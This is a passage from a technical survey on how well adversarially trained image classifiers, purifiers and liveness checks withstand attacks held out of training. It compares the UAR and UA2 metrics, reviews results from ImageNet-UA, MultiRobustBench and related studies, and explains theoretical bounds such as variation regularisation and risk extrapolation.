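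The choice of distortion sizes has a large effect on the score. Kang and colleagues show the elastic attack on a model trained against L2 attacks: at small sizes the model appears to defend well, and at large sizes it does not. To cover a comparable range for each attack, they set two limits:

- The smallest size is the largest one that costs an adversarially trained model almost nothing (its accuracy stays within 3 points of the 87% reached without attacks).
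- The largest size is the first one that pushes such a model below 25% or produces images that confuse people.

They repeatedly doubled the size between these limits, then kept the six sizes whose ATA values were closest to those of the L-infinity attack. The match is only approximate. The published ATA values sum to 356 for JPEG and 450 for fog, because a trained model still has 64.7% accuracy against fog at its largest size.

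Unlike the attainable gain, UAR does not subtract a control, so it counts accuracy that the model would have had anyway. In the earlier invented example, dividing 48 by 61 gives 79%, compared with an attainable gain of 67%. Even the clean-trained control would get 36%.

UAR also uses a more demanding reference because ATA comes from training on one attack alone, and a model usually resists an attack less well when it is also trained on others. In the 2019 experiments, a model trained only on the elastic attack reached a UAR of 91 against it, while the best model trained on elastic and L-infinity attacks together reached 65. The attainable robustness therefore depends on whether the product has to withstand one attack or several.

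The reference network stays the same whatever network the defence uses. Kang and colleagues recommend this to keep scores comparable across papers. But a larger or better pretrained network can then raise the UAR without any improvement in the defence method, and a score above 100 is possible. The clean-trained control does not have this problem, since it uses the same network as the defence.

Kang and colleagues summarise a defence by its mean unforeseen attack robustness (mUAR), which is the average UAR over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training has an mUAR of 14.0, so a low score is not evidence that a defence has helped. The L1 attack is also fairly similar to L2, which many defences train on, so the six UAR values are worth reporting separately.

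### UA2: a plain average

The later version of the benchmark uses a simpler score. Kaufmann and colleagues define UA2, unforeseen adversarial accuracy, as the average accuracy over the eight core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

Each attack has a single distortion size ε_A. The benchmark provides low, medium and high versions, and an unqualified "UA2" means the medium one. For the elastic attack, the three limits are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. These limits are not comparable with another attack's ε, because each attack measures distortion in its own units.

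UA2 is the accuracy to expect when each of the eight attacks is equally likely. It is easy to explain and needs no reference models, but it does not show how much better a defence could have done. Suppose a defence scores 30% against each of two attacks, and training directly on them would give 40% against the first and 80% against the second. Both results count equally in UA2, but they are 75% and 37.5% of the trained reference, so the defence has much more to gain against the second attack.

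UA2 and UAR scores cannot be converted into each other, so a UA2 of 20 is not necessarily worse than an mUAR of 40. UA2 is usually enough for a developer comparing several defences on the same network. UAR is more informative for telling whether a low score reflects a weak defence or a hard attack, if someone has already computed the ATA values. For a developer's own attack, which has no published ATA, training one all-attacks model is probably less work than training a series of reference models at different distortion sizes.

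### The average, the worst attack, or both

Because UA2 is an average, a model can score well above zero while failing completely against one attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large, an image classifier from 2023, has a UA2 of 19.2 but an accuracy of 0.0% against the JPEG attack, so an attacker who knows this would use JPEG.

The average is the right figure when nobody is choosing the attack in response to the defence, for instance when a researcher compares how well two training methods generalise. It also suits an operator who knows roughly how often each attack occurs, but each result should then be weighted by that frequency. If 90% of the attempts against a face check are replayed videos and 10% are masks, the weights should be 0.9 and 0.1.

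A defence's lowest score across attacks is the right figure when attackers can try several methods and keep the one that works. An evaluation of a security product should normally also include the average, which is more stable, and the score for each attack. The lowest score can only fall or stay the same as testers add attacks, so a defence tested on twenty attacks will tend to look worse than one tested on three. It is also sensitive to chance, especially when one attack has few test images.

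"Worst" can mean two things. One is the lowest accuracy for any single attack over the whole test set. The other counts a photograph as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack:

$$\min_A \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i^A)=y_i\} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_A \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i^A)=y_i\}$$

Here xᵢᴬ is photograph i after attack A, and n is the number of photographs. Suppose attack A fools the model on 40 of 100 photographs, and B fools it on a different 40. The score for the worst single attack is 60%, but it falls to 20% if the attacker can choose either attack for each photograph. The 20% score applies if the attacker can check which image works before submitting it.

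In biometrics, ISO/IEC 30107-3 is a formal standard for testing whether a device such as a face scanner detects fakes. It covers only attacks at the capture device, not the security of the whole system (ISO/IEC, 2023). Its main error measure is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which is the proportion of fakes that the system accepts as genuine, according to VU Security's vendor glossary entry *ISO/IEC 30107-3*. Another measure, BPCER, is the proportion of genuine users whom the system rejects as fakes.

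According to *ISO 30107*, an online guide to the standard, testers must report APCER separately for each "species" of fake, such as replays on a tablet, and the worst species determines the overall security level. BPCER is a single figure for all genuine users. VU Security says the standard does not define any levels. The levels that vendors advertise come from the testing programme of iBeta, a laboratory that applies the standard.

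Another invented example shows how much the rule can change a result:

| Type of fake | Attempts | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Replay on a tablet | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Silicone mask | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Pooling all 450 attempts gives an error rate of 2.7%, which mostly reflects the large number of cheap fakes in the test. Averaging the rates for the three types gives 7%. The worst-species rule gives 20%, the rate for masks, but with only 50 mask attempts the true rate could be from about 10% to 34%. More tests with printed photographs would lower the pooled rate but would not change the 20%.

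A species is usually narrower than an attack family, since a paper mask and a silicone mask can count as separate species. Reporting by species also doesn't show which fakes the vendor used to train the detector. A vendor who wants to present the mask result as held-out has to state that it used no masks to train the detector or set the threshold.

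## How much robustness do image classifiers keep against a held-out attack?

A classifier trained on one attack usually resists other attacks better than an undefended classifier does, but often much less well than it resists the one it was trained on. The loss varies widely. In a 2025 experiment, a defence lost 43 points on one unfamiliar attack and gained almost three on another.

Some of this variation may come from how far the held-out attack lies from the training attacks. It can differ from them in four ways, listed here roughly from near to far:

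- **Strength:** the same attack at a distortion size that the defence did not train on.
- **Variant:** the same kind of change, but with a different algorithm, target network or pattern.
- **Distance limit:** still a change to pixel values, but under an L2 limit, say, instead of an L-infinity limit.
- **Mechanism:** a different kind of change, such as warping the picture or adding snow.

If distance determined how much robustness is lost, the loss would grow in this order. Few of the studies were designed to test this, but their figures allow a partial answer.

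### Robustness to one attack can reduce robustness to others

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used five types of attack (L-infinity, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic) at six or seven distortion sizes each, for 32 attacks in all. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, using a single type of attack up to a chosen maximum size for each classifier, and tested every classifier against all 32 attacks. Most of these tests used attacks held out of the classifier's training, which differed from the training attacks in strength, distance limit or mechanism. The classifiers trained on attack images for all 90 passes through the data, so they were not finished models that were then fine-tuned.

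Robustness to the elastic attack transferred poorly. Classifiers trained on it resisted it better than they resisted the other four types. Training at sizes of 4 and above generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type. The elastic results may also overstate robustness, because that attack is harder to optimise. The researchers gave it 100 steps in the test, compared with 50 for the others, but were not confident that this was enough.

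Kang and colleagues measured this effect in the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, using the same 100 classes. They reported UAR, where a score of 100 matches direct training on the attack. As the elastic training size rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the score against elastic attacks rose from 68 to 81 to 91, while the score against L-infinity attacks fell from 37 to 36 to 31. An undefended classifier scored 7.3 against L-infinity attacks, so even the strongest elastic training was much better than none, though worse than milder elastic training.

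The transfer study also shows that the choice of distortion sizes can mislead. When Kang and colleagues deliberately kept only part of the range, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did over the full range. They therefore drew only conclusions that did not depend on how the sizes of two attacks are matched. For example, they concluded that L2 training is slightly better than L-infinity training, because it gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against all the others. This held at every size where L-infinity training helped.

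### Stronger L-infinity training

The 2019 version of ImageNet-UA made this comparison across a range of training perturbation sizes. The table's last column is the benchmark's mean over six attacks that none of these classifiers trained on. The L-infinity sizes are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and the L2 size is in its own units.

| Training | Accuracy on untouched photographs (%) | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
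|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

The L-infinity score rose from 46.4 at size 1 to 88.1 at size 32, with a slight peak at size 16. The score on the six other attacks peaked at 42.3 at size 4 and then fell to 31.8, almost back to its level at size 1. A developer who chose the training size by the L-infinity score alone would pick size 16 and give up about five points on the other attacks.

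Lower accuracy on untouched photographs could explain part of the fall, since a classifier that gets the original wrong will usually get the attacked version wrong too, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Relative to their values at size 4, accuracy on untouched photographs was about 16% lower at size 32, the score on the six other attacks was 25% lower, and the L2 score was 43% lower. Kang and colleagues concluded that at large sizes the classifier fits L-infinity distortions at the expense of everything else.

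The L2 column shows that the effective distance between two attacks can depend on the strength of the attacks used in training. Classifiers trained on L-infinity attacks of size 4 or smaller scored slightly higher against L2 attacks than against L-infinity ones. When the training attacks were size 32, the L2 score was less than half the L-infinity score, although the two attacks used for testing had not changed.

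L2 training did better on the unfamiliar attacks, with a best mean of 50.7. It helped substantially against all of them except fog. Training on L2 and L-infinity attacks together took twice the computation and raised the mean only to 50.9. For each attack, the best classifier trained on that attack scored much higher, above 80 and often above 90.

### Eight new mechanisms in the 2023 benchmark

The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA uses different attacks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its UA2 scores are not comparable with the UAR values above. All eight of its core attacks are new mechanisms for a classifier trained under an L-infinity or L2 limit, though JPEG is arguably closer to ordinary pixel changes than the rest. This table gives accuracies in per cent for five of the models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, with three of the eight attacks shown separately:

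| Model and training | Untouched | L-infinity at 4/255 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 at size 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
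| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attack images | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 27.7 |

L-infinity training raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy on the unfamiliar attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%, but lowered its accuracy on untouched photographs by almost 22 points. L2 training raised the average to 13.9%, with a slightly smaller drop on untouched photographs. The L-infinity-trained model scored 38.9% on the attack it saw in training, but the gap between this and its 10.0% on the others is somewhat inflated, because the test on the seen attack used only half the distortion size used in training.

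Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, in line with the 2019 findings. In their figures, however, the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, where the L2-trained network scored 39.7% and the L-infinity-trained one 6.9%. On the other seven attacks, the two networks averaged 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. The recommendation is reasonable for a developer who expects JPEG-like attacks, but these results give no reason to expect L2 training to help more than L-infinity training against warping or snow.

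In the 2023 experiments, the unseen score rose from 6.4% to 7.9% to 10.0% as the L-infinity training size increased from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. This does not contradict the 2019 peak, since the 2019 score fell clearly only above size 8, and the 2023 experiments stopped at 8.

DINOv2, an image model that learned from 142 million unlabelled photographs, had the highest average without any training on attack images. Its lead over the much smaller ViT-base depends on one attack, the coloured polygons of Kaleidoscope. Over the other seven attacks, ViT-base averages 28.3% and DINOv2 25.1%. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attack training. It does show that a model can become fairly robust to unfamiliar attacks without attack training and still be weak against the standard L-infinity attack.

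DINOv2 also did well in more recent tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models under six kinds of alteration, including colour shifts, geometric masks, pasted objects and changes of artistic style. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average attack success rate (the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration), at 10.3%. These alterations were not optimised against the model under test, so they are easier to withstand than the ImageNet-UA attacks.

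### Good averages, very poor worst cases

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. These include L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, colour shifts, two attacks that move pixels, and two JPEG attacks. For each of the 180 attacks, a classifier's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained directly on that attack, so a score of 100 means the two were equally accurate.

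The best average score was 67.76, but this is only partly a held-out result, because most of the classifiers had trained on L2 or L-infinity attacks, which are among the nine types. The best worst-case score was 3.30, so for each of the 16 classifiers, at least one attack left it with 3.3% or less of the specialist's accuracy. Its actual accuracy under that attack must have been 3.3% or lower, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

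Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to defend against. The best scores were 38.48 on the elastic attack and 50.35 on StAdv, which shifts pixels by small amounts. None of the three classifiers with the best overall averages achieved either score. All 16 classifiers were trained on changes to pixel values or on a perceptual distance limit, so for most of them, attacks that move pixels probably differed most in mechanism from their training.

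A further experiment with classifiers trained under a perceptual limit gave a result similar to the 2019 one for stronger L-infinity training. As training went on, the average score generally rose and the worst-case score fell. Dai and colleagues looked at each attack type separately and found that the worst-case score fell only for elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average but left the worst case about the same. A developer who watched only the average would have judged both the longer training and the added images to be improvements.

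### An image restorer tested on DeepFool

In *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to the standard held-out design. It tests a restorer they built from two networks. One redraws the attacked picture, and the other judges, patch by patch, whether the result looks real. The training also rewards the first network for keeping its output close to the original photograph.

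They trained six restorers, each on images from one attack, and a seventh on images from all six. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM, a close relative of PGD), MI-FGSM (which carries momentum from one step to the next), Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that takes an image across the classifier's decision boundary, was used only in testing. The classifier was Inception v3, and the test set had 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Without a defence, the classifier was right on 76.8% of untouched photographs and 0.4% of those attacked with DeepFool.

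| Restorer trained on | Seen attack (%) | DeepFool (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2 | 70.3 | 54.6 |
| BIM | 71.8 | 72.1 | 41.2 |
| PGD | 71.1 | 73.8 | 27.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 71.5 | 73.9 | 53.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.1 | 72.7 | 61.9 |
| AutoAttack | 70.8 | 72.1 | 70.8 (seen) |
| All six | 68.8 (average) | 72.3 | 70.4 (seen) |

Every restorer did at least as well on DeepFool as on the attack it was trained on, so the seen-unseen gap is slightly negative for all of them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that their method works against attacks it was not trained on.

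Another of their results suggests that DeepFool is an easy test. They combined wavelet denoising, which filters out fine noise, with super-resolution, which redraws the picture in greater detail. Neither method trains on attack images, yet together they brought accuracy on DeepFool images to 70.8%, compared with 72.3% for the restorer trained on all six attacks. With 5,000 photographs, a difference of 1.5 points is not much larger than sampling error, so training on attacks may have contributed very little. A likely reason is that DeepFool makes such small changes that almost any processing disturbs them. Similarly, the researchers found that saving attacked images and loading them again noticeably improved the accuracy of classifiers, so they skipped that step in their tests.

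AutoAttack was a much harder test for the restorers that had not trained on it. The restorer trained on PGD fell from 71.1% accuracy on PGD to 27.8% on AutoAttack, although two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are refined versions of PGD. The wavelet and super-resolution filter, which is general-purpose, reached 67.4% on AutoAttack. The undefended accuracies are the same in both experiments, which suggests that they used the same attack images. If so, the PGD restorer was about 40 points worse than the filter against AutoAttack. Square Attack, another part of AutoAttack, may be the cause, because it changes blocks of neighbouring pixels and leaves a different kind of trace. The published scores do not separate the four attacks, so they cannot confirm this.

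The restorer trained on AutoAttack transferred well in the opposite direction, scoring between 64.5% and 72.1% on all the other attacks. If the researchers had held out AutoAttack instead of DeepFool, five of the six single-attack restorers would have shown gaps of 8 to 43 points.

They also changed the classifier under attack, using a restorer trained on attacks against Inception v3 to protect two other networks. On PGD images, the restorer raised Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy from 8.7% to 70.1%, about 90% of the network's accuracy on untouched photographs passed through the restorer. It raised ResNet-50-v2's accuracy from 1.7% to 47.8%, about 75% of that network's accuracy on the same kind of photographs. On AutoAttack images, the corresponding shares were 95% and 63%. With the restorer, Inception-ResNet-v2 therefore lost little accuracy to the attacks, while ResNet-50-v2 lost a fair amount.

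The CIFAR-10 results raise a different concern because the classifier was more accurate on restored attack images than on untouched ones. It correctly classified 89.6% of untouched images, compared with 94.6% of restored FGSM images, 92.9% of restored PGD images and 91.6% of restored Carlini-Wagner images. The restorer had trained on all three attacks. The higher accuracy may come from the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found, or the restorer may make every image easier to classify. Passing untouched images through the restorer would help distinguish these explanations, and testing a held-out attack that leaves a different pattern would be a further check.

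In all these tests, the attacks targeted the classifier without the restorer in front of it. A later section covers attackers who take the restorer into account.

### A purifier that looks for disturbed patches

A purifier that relies on a general effect of tampering might avoid depending on particular training attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some patches of a picture and rebuilds them from the rest. To rebuild a patch of an untouched picture, the network relies mostly on similar patches. When AutoAttack has altered the picture, even if the change is too small to see, the network gives a lot of weight to distant and dissimilar patches, and the rebuilt picture is visibly worse. The purifier adjusts the incoming picture to reduce this disturbance. A second version also fine-tunes the network using the classifier's errors.

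Their theoretical argument is a lower bound on the error in the rebuilt picture. In simplified form,

$$L_{\text{attacked}} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{clean}} + c\,\|A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{clean}}\|^2 - b$$

Here L is the reconstruction error, A is the table of weights the network gives to each patch when it rebuilds another, and b and c are constants. No term depends on the type of attack, so the argument applies in principle to L1 and L2 attacks as much as to L-infinity ones.

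The bound shows that if an attack changes the weights a lot, the reconstruction error must be large. It does not show that every successful attack changes the weights, or that changing them back restores the correct label. An attack that fools the classifier but barely affects the autoencoder would leave the purifier with little to correct. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect some transfer to new distance limits, but a held-out test is still necessary.

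### New mask shapes and new mask colours

The experiment by Zimmerli and colleagues includes actual fine-tuning, with variants of a single attack as the held-out cases. The attack lays a semi-transparent geometric pattern over the photograph. The researchers took three ResNet-50 classifiers that had already learned ImageNet and fine-tuned each for three passes through the data, with masks on half of the photographs:

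- The first model trained on one pattern in one colour scheme.
- The second trained on the same pattern in two colour schemes.
- The third trained on random patterns in the same two colour schemes.

The next test used other patterns, a rotation of 45 degrees and a colour scheme that none of the three models had trained on. Robustness carried over to new shapes, scales and rotations, but not to the new colours. Training on two colour schemes instead of one was evidently not enough to make the models' robustness independent of colour.

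The researchers compared the first model with people, which gives some idea of how well it transferred to new shapes. The task was to sort photographs into ten easily distinguished classes despite a pattern the model had not trained on, in the familiar colours, at up to twice the opacity used in fine-tuning. Six people were right more than 93% of the time at every opacity, though each saw only 25 pictures per level. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a DINOv2 model came closest to human accuracy, but an ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even at the lowest opacity. At the highest opacity, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people recognised.

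These masks are fixed patterns that no algorithm adjusts to the model. An attacker who searched for the most damaging colours might do considerably more harm than the one new colour scheme in this test.

### Does the loss grow with distance?

The 2019 ImageNet-UA figures are the best available check because UAR partly corrects for how hard each attack is. Subtracting the score of the ordinary classifier gives the improvement that attack training brought:

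| Training | Gain on L-infinity | Gain on L2 | Mean gain on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, size 1 | 39.1 | 37.0 | 16.7 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 64.8 | 56.4 | 28.3 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 80.8 | 24.7 | 17.8 |
| L2, size 2400 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 36.7 |

For all four classifiers, the gain is smallest on the six other attacks, most of which use new mechanisms. Changing the distance limit reduced robustness only slightly, except after very strong L-infinity training. The low scores on pixel-moving attacks in MultiRobustBench fit the same pattern.

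Some changes in strength belong further from the near end of the list. The classifier trained at L-infinity size 1 scored 46.4 across the six L-infinity test sizes, five of which were larger than its training size, while the one trained at size 16 scored 89.1. That 43-point loss comes from strength alone and is larger than the loss from most changes of distance limit in the table. Attacks weaker than those in training seem to do much less harm. Zhang and colleagues trained their restorers at 16/255 and found fairly stable accuracy against PGD and MI-FGSM at 2/255, 5/255 and 10/255.

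Robustness is hardest to predict against new variants of the training attack. The restorer trained on PGD lost nothing on BIM or MI-FGSM, which are close relatives of PGD, but lost 43 points on AutoAttack, which is partly built from PGD. In the mask experiment, rotating the pattern and recolouring it were both small changes to the training attack, but the models were robust only to the rotation.

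The order therefore describes average results reasonably well for classifiers trained under L-infinity or L2 limits, provided that the test attacks are no stronger than those in training. It is a poor guide to the score on any single held-out attack, so a developer who has tested a defence on one attack similar to a training attack still needs to test it on the other similar attacks.

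## What decides whether robustness carries over?

Theoretical work offers two explanations for why a defence resists one unfamiliar attack and fails on another. Some pairs of attacks destroy opposite parts of the evidence in an image, so no classifier can resist both. For other pairs, whether robustness carries over depends on how far each attack can move the classifier's internal features, and training can limit that movement.

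### A task in which two attacks conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a simple task in which robustness to small L-infinity noise and robustness to small shifts and rotations are nearly exclusive. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image has one strong pixel, x₀, and d weak ones:

$$x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\ 1/\alpha^2), \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\alpha/\sqrt{d},\ 1)$$

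Here 𝒩 is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance, and α is a constant. Suppose α = 3 and d = 10,000. The strong pixel averages +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of one third, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. Each weak pixel averages only +0.03 or −0.03 with a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost useless alone. But the sum of all the weak pixels averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right just as often as the strong pixel's.

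A classifier can use either source of evidence, and each attack ruins one of them:

- **L-infinity noise** of size 0.06 barely affects the strong pixel, but it can move the sum of the weak pixels from +300 to −300. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong pixel.
- **A small shift or rotation** moves the strong pixel to one of N nearby positions (49 for shifts of up to three pixels each way) and hardly changes the sum. A robust classifier has to rely on the weak pixels. Searching for the strong pixel doesn't help much, because a value near 1 is common among the weak ones.

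The proof makes nearly the same image from both classes. Take an image of class +1 and let the noise flip the weak pixels. The strong pixel now points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Then take an image of class −1 and let the spatial attack move a nearby pixel with a value around +1 into the strong pixel's place. The result again has a strong pixel that points to +1 and weak pixels that point to −1. Whatever a classifier answers, it is wrong about one of the two. Its error rate, averaged over both attacks, is therefore at least

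$$\tfrac{1}{2} - O(1/\sqrt{N})$$

The second term shrinks as the number of positions grows, which is why the two kinds of robustness are only "nearly" exclusive. For L-infinity and L1 attacks, a similar argument gives an error rate of exactly one half, the same as guessing.

Real photographs have more than two sources of evidence, and the conflict seems much milder in them. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained classifier had 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks and about 9% against rotations and shifts. A classifier trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% against L-infinity attacks. A third classifier, trained on whichever attack did more damage to each image, had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either. Without any trade-off it could have reached at most 71.0%, so the conflict lowered accuracy by about five points. Most of the failure on the held-out attack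 therefore came from not having trained on it. A developer can check for a conflict by comparing a model trained on all the attacks with models trained on each attack alone.

### The variation bound

If two attacks don't conflict, a classifier trained on one may still fail on the other. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, put a limit on this failure. They divide the classifier f into a feature extractor h and a final part g that turns features into class scores. For an attack N, let N(x) be all the images it can make from photograph x, including x itself. The variation of h under N is

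$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

This is the largest distance between the features of any two images that the attack can make from the same photograph, averaged over photographs.

Let S be the seen attack and T an unseen attack that can make every image S can make, and more. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses under each attack. The constant ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and σ limits how fast the class scores can change with the features. The bound follows in three steps:

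1. The most damaging image under S is also an image that T can make.
2. Its features therefore lie no further from those of the most damaging image under T than the maximum distance in the definition of V.
3. Multiplying that distance by ρ and σ gives the largest possible difference in loss for that photograph, and averaging over photographs gives the bound.

The bound is informative only when the variation is small. Suppose the features are the classifier's raw class scores (logits) and the loss is cross-entropy, for which ρ is √2. If the variation under T is 0.2, the loss can rise by at most 0.28. If the variation is 5, the bound allows a rise of 7.1, although a classifier that guesses among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. A small gap doesn't prove that a classifier is good, because one that gives every image the same features has zero variation and no gap but can only guess.

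T must contain S, which rules out the usual held-out test, where an elastic attack replaces PGD instead of being added to it. Dai and colleagues met this requirement in their experiments by letting the attacker use either the seen attack or the new one on each image.

A further difficulty is that nobody can compute V(h, T) without having T. The researchers therefore assume an expansion function s, which relates the variation under the two attacks:

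$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

The function must increase with its input and approach zero as its input does. It exists for linear feature extractors under L-infinity, L2 and similar limits, provided the extractor doesn't nearly ignore any direction. It can't exist in general if S contains only the untouched photograph, because the variation under S is then always zero, whatever T contains. For neural networks there is no proof either way. The researchers measured 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each seen attack, and under L-infinity and L2 limits the variation under the unseen attack always stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope.

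Where such a function exists, reducing variation under the seen attack also lowers the bound for the unseen one. This leads to a training objective with an extra penalty, called variation regularisation:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For the second, PGD perturbs two copies of the photograph to move their features as far apart as the limit allows. The weight λ sets how much this distance counts.

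On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised an L2-trained ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% when the attacker could choose between the attack seen in training and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly. When the choice also included L-infinity attacks, stronger L2 attacks and recolouring, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 11.8%. Accuracy on untouched images fell by about three points for this model and by ten points for the L-infinity-trained version. The researchers caution that the bound can be loose and may predict losses on unseen attacks poorly, so the experiments are better evidence for the penalty than the theorem is.

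### How much regularisation gains on ImageNet-UA's attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested the penalty on a wider range of attacks, including the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA, which they ran on CIFAR-10. They also tried a penalty that takes less compute and uses random Gaussian noise instead of an attack. It penalises the distance between an image's logits with and without the noise. The last column below averages their results for the eight core attacks. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

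| Training | Untouched images | StAdv | Recolouring | Mean of eight core attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 49.6 |
| L2 + variation penalty | 90.0 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 52.5 |
| L2 + noise penalty | 86.9 | 16.5 | 58.3 | 52.1 |
| L-infinity | 85.5 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 51.4 |
| L-infinity + variation penalty | 82.6 | 19.0 | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| L-infinity + noise penalty | 80.7 | 34.6 | 70.5 | 51.7 |

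On the eight core attacks, the variation penalty gained 2.9 points after L2 training and only 0.5 after L-infinity training. On StAdv it gained about 13 points in both cases. A developer who held out only StAdv would have formed a much better opinion of the method than one who held out the core attacks. (These means are not comparable with UA2 scores on ImageNet, where a classifier has to choose among 1,000 classes.)

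The noise penalty did about as well as the variation penalty on unseen attacks, though it caused a larger drop in accuracy on untouched images. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the classifier less sensitive to small changes of any kind.

### Equal losses on the training attacks

Variation regularisation needs only one training attack, but Risk Extrapolation (REx) needs several because it learns from the differences between them. Researchers first developed REx for ordinary changes in data, such as photographs from different cameras, where each source is called a domain. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues treat each attack as a domain in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022). To check that attacks leave different traces, they fine-tuned a vision transformer to identify which attack had altered an image. The model was right 45.1% of the time, compared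 with 11% for guessing.

REx adds the variance of the losses to their average:

$$L_{\mathrm{REx}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_j \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_k)$$

Here L_j is the average loss on training attack j, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 on three attacks, and another has 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The first has the lower average, 1.0 against 1.1. With β = 1, adding the variance brings the totals to 1.51 and 1.11, so the second is better under the training objective. The idea is that unequal losses show a weakness to whatever distinguishes the attacks, and a new attack may exploit the same weakness more strongly. Ibrahim and colleagues switch the penalty on only after accuracy on the training attacks has levelled off or peaked.

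Their main score counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands every attack in a group. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained on untouched images, L-infinity PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They withheld L1 and L2 PGD, stronger settings of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and AutoAttack. Against the withheld group, REx raised accuracy from 3.4% to 25.9%, and the figures were the same when the training attacks were included. Accuracy on untouched digits fell from 99.0% to 90.0%. When they trained on PGD under three distance limits instead, REx raised accuracy only from 1.2% to 8.1%. Part of this difference may be because the withheld group contains stronger versions of two attacks from the first training set.

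The CIFAR-10 result, an improvement from 16.9% to 23.5%, is harder to interpret. It covers seen and unseen attacks together, and the 16.9% belongs to a classifier trained on L-infinity PGD alone. The groups in this table leave out one Carlini-Wagner setting that was too strong for every model:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | All attacks | Attacks this model never saw | Attacks no model saw | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
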